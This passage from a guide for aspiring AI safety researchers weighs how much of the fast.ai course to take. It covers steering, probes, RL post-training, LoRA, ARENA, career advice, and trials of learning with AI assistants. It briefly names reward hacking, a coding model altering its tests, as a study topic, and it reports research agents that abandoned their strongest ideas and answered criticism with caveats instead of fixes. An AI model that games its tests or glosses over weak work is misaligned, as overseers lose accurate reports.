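| Evaluate a chat model | 1: can choose baselines and inspect errors | 1: can also track experiments |

Part 2 helps most with tasks that involve a network's internals. Its graduates could write a steering experiment after a day or two of working with a language model. For example, they could collect one layer's activations for 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, subtract the sad average from the happy average, and add the difference to the residual stream while the model writes. Another model could then rate how happy the answers sound. The knowledge they lack is mainly about language models, such as which token's activations to use and how to tell a happier answer from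 a broken one.

Part 1 graduates are closer to training a probe than their score might suggest. The Transformers library returns every layer's activations if the user sets one option, so they don't need hooks, and they can pass the activations to the logistic regression they know from lesson 5. They could have a first result within hours. But they would probably have to look up what the dimensions of the activation arrays mean, and might not notice if they had read a padding token's activations by mistake.

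A newcomer to sparse autoencoders only needs to use one that somebody else has trained. This involves running text through the language model, passing one layer's activations to the autoencoder, and looking at which latents activate. Part 2's lessons on building autoencoders help learners understand the reconstruction error, but they cover more than this task requires.

### Rewards, several GPUs and evaluations

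Companies turn a pretrained language model into a chat model through *post-training*, which usually includes reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and two are correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. A simple method subtracts this average from each reward, which gives each correct answer an *advantage* of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A penalty often also keeps the model close to its starting point.

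A part 2 graduate could write this update as a new loss in miniai, but she would have to unlearn several habits. In the course, the training data are fixed before training starts, but here the model generates its own data, which change as it learns. The loss is also no longer a good measure of progress, so she has to watch the reward and read the answers. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Part 2 overview* lists no reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to study reward hacking, such as a coding model altering its tests.

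Researchers need several GPUs mostly because training a large model can take more memory than one GPU has. Training every weight of an 8-billion-weight model with Adam typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, which covers the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's records. The total is about 128 gigabytes before counting activations, and a common research GPU has 80. The researcher can split the weights across GPUs or use *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a LoRA of rank 16 trains two thin matrices with about 131,000 weights in total, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million.

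LoRA lets a newcomer run many fine-tuning experiments on one GPU, so this gap is less urgent than it looks in the table. Learners in part 2 use Accelerate, Hugging Face's library for running PyTorch on different hardware, but *Part 2 overview* lists it only under training with less precise numbers. Learners who move to eight GPUs should check the batch size. If each GPU processes four examples, each update uses 32 instead of four, so the run differs from a one-GPU run in batch size as well as hardware.

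Evaluation work requires the least new mathematics. A part 1 graduate knows to keep test data separate, try a simple baseline and read the errors, all of which apply to chat models, but has not practised writing scenarios, giving a model tools or checking a model that grades answers. Part 2 adds little because its main measure of quality compares generated images with real ones.

### The shortest way into ARENA

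ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a programme in London that trains people for technical work in AI safety. It publishes its exercises for free, so they are a practical next step for people who cannot attend. ARENA expects good Python and a working knowledge of linear algebra, probability and calculus. Howard teaches the calculus and matrix products that learners need for the fast.ai course, but ARENA expects more mathematics, especially probability.

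The first ARENA chapter covers array operations, convolutional networks and ResNets, optimisers, backpropagation and image generators. Part 2 graduates have built all of these in some form, so they can use the exercises to test themselves and skip what they can already do. The exercises are more demanding than a video because learners get a description, an unfinished function and a set of tests, and have to write the code themselves. Learners who mostly typed along with Howard will soon find out which parts they understood.

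In the transformer chapter, learners first build GPT-2. They turn text into tokens, write each component including the mask and the unembedding, train a small model to predict the next token, and try several ways of sampling. A harder exercise adds the cache. These tasks cover almost exactly what lesson 24 leaves out. Learners then study hooks, attention patterns and other interpretability methods. Later chapters cover reinforcement learning and evaluations.

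From part 1, the shortest bridge has three steps:

1. Learn to handle arrays with einsum and einops, a library that rearranges dimensions by name. ARENA's preparatory exercises cover both, and Nanda and Smith warn strongly against manipulating arrays without them.
2. Write a small network as a PyTorch module and train it on handwritten digits without fastai, then add layer normalisation and a connection that adds a layer's input to its output.
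3. Watch the attention half of lesson 24, after the break. Howard demonstrates most of it on random numbers, so learners can follow it without having built miniai. Then work through the three-token example by hand and write code that reproduces it.

This would probably take two or three weeks of part-time study, and much less for someone who already knows PyTorch. It skips the samplers, most of the image networks and the rest of miniai. Learners should still work through backpropagation once, either in lesson 13 or in ARENA's first chapter, because they will need gradients for almost any experiment that changes a model.

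A part 2 graduate can start the transformer chapter almost immediately. A good warm-up is to add a causal mask to Howard's attention code, check that changing the last token leaves every earlier output the same, and then replace the image input with token embeddings. After that, the learner can practise with Nanda and Smith's template notebook, which comes with tests. Nanda and Smith tell learners to fill it in without copying and pasting. An AI assistant could complete it in under a minute, but the learner would then miss the practice of finding a misplaced mask.

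## How much of the course to take, and in what order

In 2018, a well-known career guide for AI safety named part 1 as one of two courses to start with. By 2025, the organisation behind that guide had published a list of recommended courses that didn't include it. By then, safety research had moved to language models, and learners had more specialised courses to choose from. AI systems can now write most of the code that learners practise writing, so it is less clear how much of the course is worth a learner's time.

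### Career advice from 2018 to 2025

In its 2018 guide *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours recommends that software engineers new to machine learning spend a few hours a week on either part 1 or Google's Machine Learning Crash Course. After that, they should expect to spend at least 200 hours implementing and debugging algorithms. 80,000 Hours suggests picking a subfield, reading a few dozen of its main papers, and reimplementing a few of the methods.

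In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith (2022) recommended fast.ai for practical experience, together with a more conventional course by Andrew Ng or Yann LeCun. People who already knew some deep learning would probably do better with PyTorch's own tutorials. Nanda and Smith call fast.ai a good introduction to machine learning for future interpretability researchers, but "a fair bit more effort than is necessary", and suggest a single video by Karpathy instead.

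80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (June 2025) lists five courses: ARENA, BlueDot Impact's AI alignment course, Karpathy's Zero to Hero, Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum, and a Google machine learning course. The list isn't presented as complete, so the omission of fast.ai is not a judgment against it. The advisers apparently still see a use for general introductions, since the list includes a course from Google, whose crash course was the other recommendation in 2018.

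None of these guides explains the change, but it probably reflects a shift in safety research towards language models. In 2018, 80,000 Hours suggested four subfields: reinforcement learning, defences against adversarial examples, proofs about how networks behave, and interpretability. Much of the research on adversarial examples and interpretability used images at the time. By 2022, Rogers-Smith put language models first among the papers to reproduce and advised against starting with reinforcement learning. fast.ai never released the language lessons that would have kept its course up to date with this shift. ARENA covers much of the same groundwork and goes on to transformers.

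All of this advice is expert opinion. The 200-hour figure comes from the experience of people who had made the move, and nobody compared them with people who had prepared differently.

The detailed case study in the 2018 guide doesn't mention fast.ai. In January 2018, Daniel Ziegler was a strong programmer who knew only the basics of machine learning. On the advice of Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, he spent about six full-time weeks on reinforcement learning with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 papers, at about two hours each, and spent two to ten days implementing each algorithm. They debugged one until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's version. Ziegler then joined the team and later wished he had spent a little more time on the concepts and the mathematics.

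He is one successful applicant, and the head of the team he wanted to join advised him. A similar story from a fast.ai graduate would have the same weakness as the course's own success stories. It would be more useful to survey everyone who applies to a programme such as ARENA and compare applicants with similar programming experience who took different courses.

### The cost in hours

The first row below uses Howard's 2019 estimate of about ten hours of assignments per lesson. The other rows assume the current lessons take the same amount of time.

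| Course | Hours of video | Hours of assignments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 edition, 7 lessons | 14 | 70 | 84 |
| Part 1, 9 lessons | 13.5 | 90 | about 104 |
| Part 2, 17 lessons | 30 | 170 | about 200 |

The estimate for part 1 is probably a little high, because the bonus lesson on ethics needs less practice. The estimate for part 2 may be too low, because its material is harder. The two estimates total about 300 hours.

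A newcomer to mechanistic interpretability should probably spend no more than a month on the basics before trying small research projects. A month of full-time study is about 160 hours. Part 1 would take up almost two thirds of that, and both parts together would take 300 hours, or nearly two months. Someone with a job who studies ten hours a week would need more than half a year to finish both.

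Part 2's 200 hours equal 25 working days, enough for five small experiments of a week each. A learner who ran those experiments instead would know less about image generators, but would have had five chances to learn from choosing a bad baseline.

### A trial of learning with an assistant

Much of this time goes into writing code that an AI assistant could produce in seconds. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less with such help. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half, chosen at random, had access to a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could solve both tasks correctly. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

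The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the average person without the assistant did better than about 77% of those with it. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

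The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, although everyone who had it finished both tasks and four people without it did not. The groups differed most on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them. The debugging gap should concern safety experimenters, who need to notice when code runs but measures the wrong thing.

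Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people with AI into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
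| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, and the twelve in the bottom three about 33%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked about concepts may simply have been more curious or better programmers. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which probably encouraged some to skip the explanations. A course gives learners more time and a better reason to understand the code.

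*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several other trials, which had mixed results on whether AI help harms learning overall. In one with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unassisted performance by about 0.42. In both cases, people who had the AI produce the answer did worse than those who asked for explanations or hints, but this comparison is again weakened because participants chose how to use the AI.

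It is safest for a student to ask the AI assistant about ideas but write the important code without it. In lesson 5, for example, she could ask why the gradients need resetting after each update, but write the training loop herself. She may need to switch the assistant off, because in two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway.

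An assistant can also create good debugging exercises. The learner gives it a working program and asks it to add one mistake that raises no error, such as reading a padding token's activations or shifting the labels by one. She then has to find the mistake by measuring what the program does.

### Small steps and vibe coding

In How To Solve It With Code, Howard tries to teach programmers to work with AI without losing their understanding. He says learners write a line or two, have the AI suggest the next piece, and continue in small steps instead of requesting hundreds of lines at once. They need to know only basic ideas such as loops and variables. The first class sold out within 24 hours in November 2024, and Howard scheduled a new version for November 2025.

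The method resembles the better patterns in the trial, so it may well help people learn. Howard cites hundreds of comments from former students, which show that they liked the course but don't show how much they can do without the AI.

Howard worries about working engineers as well as beginners. In *Build to Last* (2025), he describes junior engineers who "vibe-code" through problems without understanding the solutions, and asks whether the industry is heading toward a point where nobody understands how anything works.

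Vibe coding means having AI produce large amounts of complex code, often without anyone intending to read it. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026) compares it to gambling. On some slot machines, a player can bet 20 cents, win back 15, and hear celebratory music despite losing five cents. Thomas thinks that producing a lot of new code can feel like progress in the same way, even if the code is full of hidden bugs.

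Her evidence that AI slows programmers down is weaker. She cites a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Birchtree's blog post *The data has changed* replies that METR itself said the study did not show that AI fails to speed up most developers. The tools have also improved a lot since early 2025. The study is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which was another of Thomas's points.

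### Agents that can do the engineering

Some people would say that Howard and Thomas are defending a skill that is losing its value. The best evidence for this is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), though the agents they tested failed at the research itself. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the AI model, and access to GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

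The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed rented GPU machines that kept crashing, and wrote complete papers. One caught its own statistical mistake when a replication seemed to reverse its finding. People patched a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but didn't help with the experiments. Before the runs, nine of eleven surveyed collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

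The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reasonable ideas at first, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found nothing useful, and concluded that no such signal existed. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

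Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to other approaches. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model and software, they saw much the same failures.

These results do weaken the case for spending hundreds of hours on coding practice. In 2022, according to Rogers-Smith, DeepMind was interested in candidates who could reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours, and a staff member at the safety organisation Redwood Research thought anyone who could write a transformer in PyTorch should already be talking to Redwood. An agent can now do much of this work, so being able to do it should be weaker evidence of a candidate's skill. Spending the time on statistics and experimental design might help more.

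AI agents may also acquire research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better research agents. But they can't tell whether their AI reviewers were reliable, because both papers they reviewed were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

The argument is convincing about writing code but much less so about understanding it. Anthropic similarly says, in its summary of Shen and Tamkin's trial, that people still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI where the stakes are high. In the persona paper, the reviewer noticed that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied and measured them in a way that might be circular. Someone who had never built an experiment would be less likely to notice these problems.

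A reasonable compromise is to write each important piece by hand once, including a training loop, an attention block and a hook. The learner can then let an assistant write most of the code and spend the time saved on checking the data, choosing controls and deciding what result would change her mind.

### Three routes

The routes below use the same estimate of ten hours of assignments per lesson, except for lessons the learner only watches. The choice of lessons is a matter of judgement, and anyone who finds an assignment easy should move on.

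| Learner | From part 1 | From part 2 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer new to machine learning | Lessons 1 to 6, with assignments for 3, 4 and 5 | Lessons 13, 16 and 17; the attention half of 24 | About 85 |
| Machine learning engineer | Nothing | Hooks in 16 and attention in 24, if they are new | Up to 25 |
| Mathematician who codes little | Lessons 1, 3, 4 and 5, with assignments for the last three | Lessons 11, 13, 14 and 16; the attention half of 24 | About 95, after learning Python |

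A programmer new to machine learning gets the most from part 1. She should take lesson 5 before lesson 4, so that she has written a training loop before she uses Hugging Face's Trainer, which runs the loop for her. Lesson 6 is useful for its advice on baselines, but she can skip the homework. Lessons 7 and 8 can wait, because she will meet embeddings again in transformer exercises and may never need convolutions.

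She should then go straight to the attention half of lesson 24 and build a small GPT. The lessons on backpropagation, hooks and initialisation will make more sense once she has a language model to debug. This route takes about 215 fewer hours than the full course, and the time saved would cover the 200 hours of implementation that 80,000 Hours recommended. If she already knows that she wants to do interpretability, Karpathy's videos could replace most of part 1.

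A machine learning engineer can find out in a weekend how much of the course she needs by trying to write GPT-2 without an AI assistant. If she succeeds, she can skip the course. She should instead choose a safety paper with public code, reproduce its result for the unmodified model, and then change one thing. She can use AI freely for this code because she can check it.

Her weak point is more likely to be a habit of improving a score without asking what it measures. Before each run, she could write down the result that would make her abandon the idea, and how much data she would need to trust that result. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments gave up on their best ideas because they didn't do this well.

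The mathematician already has the deep understanding of linear algebra that Nanda and Smith want interpretability researchers to have, including why a vector space has no single natural set of axes. But she lacks the year of coding experience the course expects. She should learn basic Python first and write small programs without AI, since she can't yet tell whether an assistant's code is right. Shen and Tamkin tested only people with more than a year of Python, so their results provide little evidence about how an assistant affects a complete beginner.

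Some of part 2 suits her better than it suits most programmers. Lessons 11 and 13 implement matrix multiplication and the chain rule in code. She already understands the mathematics, so she can concentrate on array shapes and debugging. She should derive the gradients herself before watching Howard do it, then check her code with finite differences.

She may also not need to become an engineer. Rogers-Smith describes theoretical safety research that involves mostly proofs and writing, with little or no programming. To find out whether it suits her, she could spend about 50 hours reading about one mathematical topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it. Together, that is roughly as long as the fast.ai lessons would take. Rogers-Smith warns that this path is riskier because it builds fewer transferable skills and has fewer established jobs.
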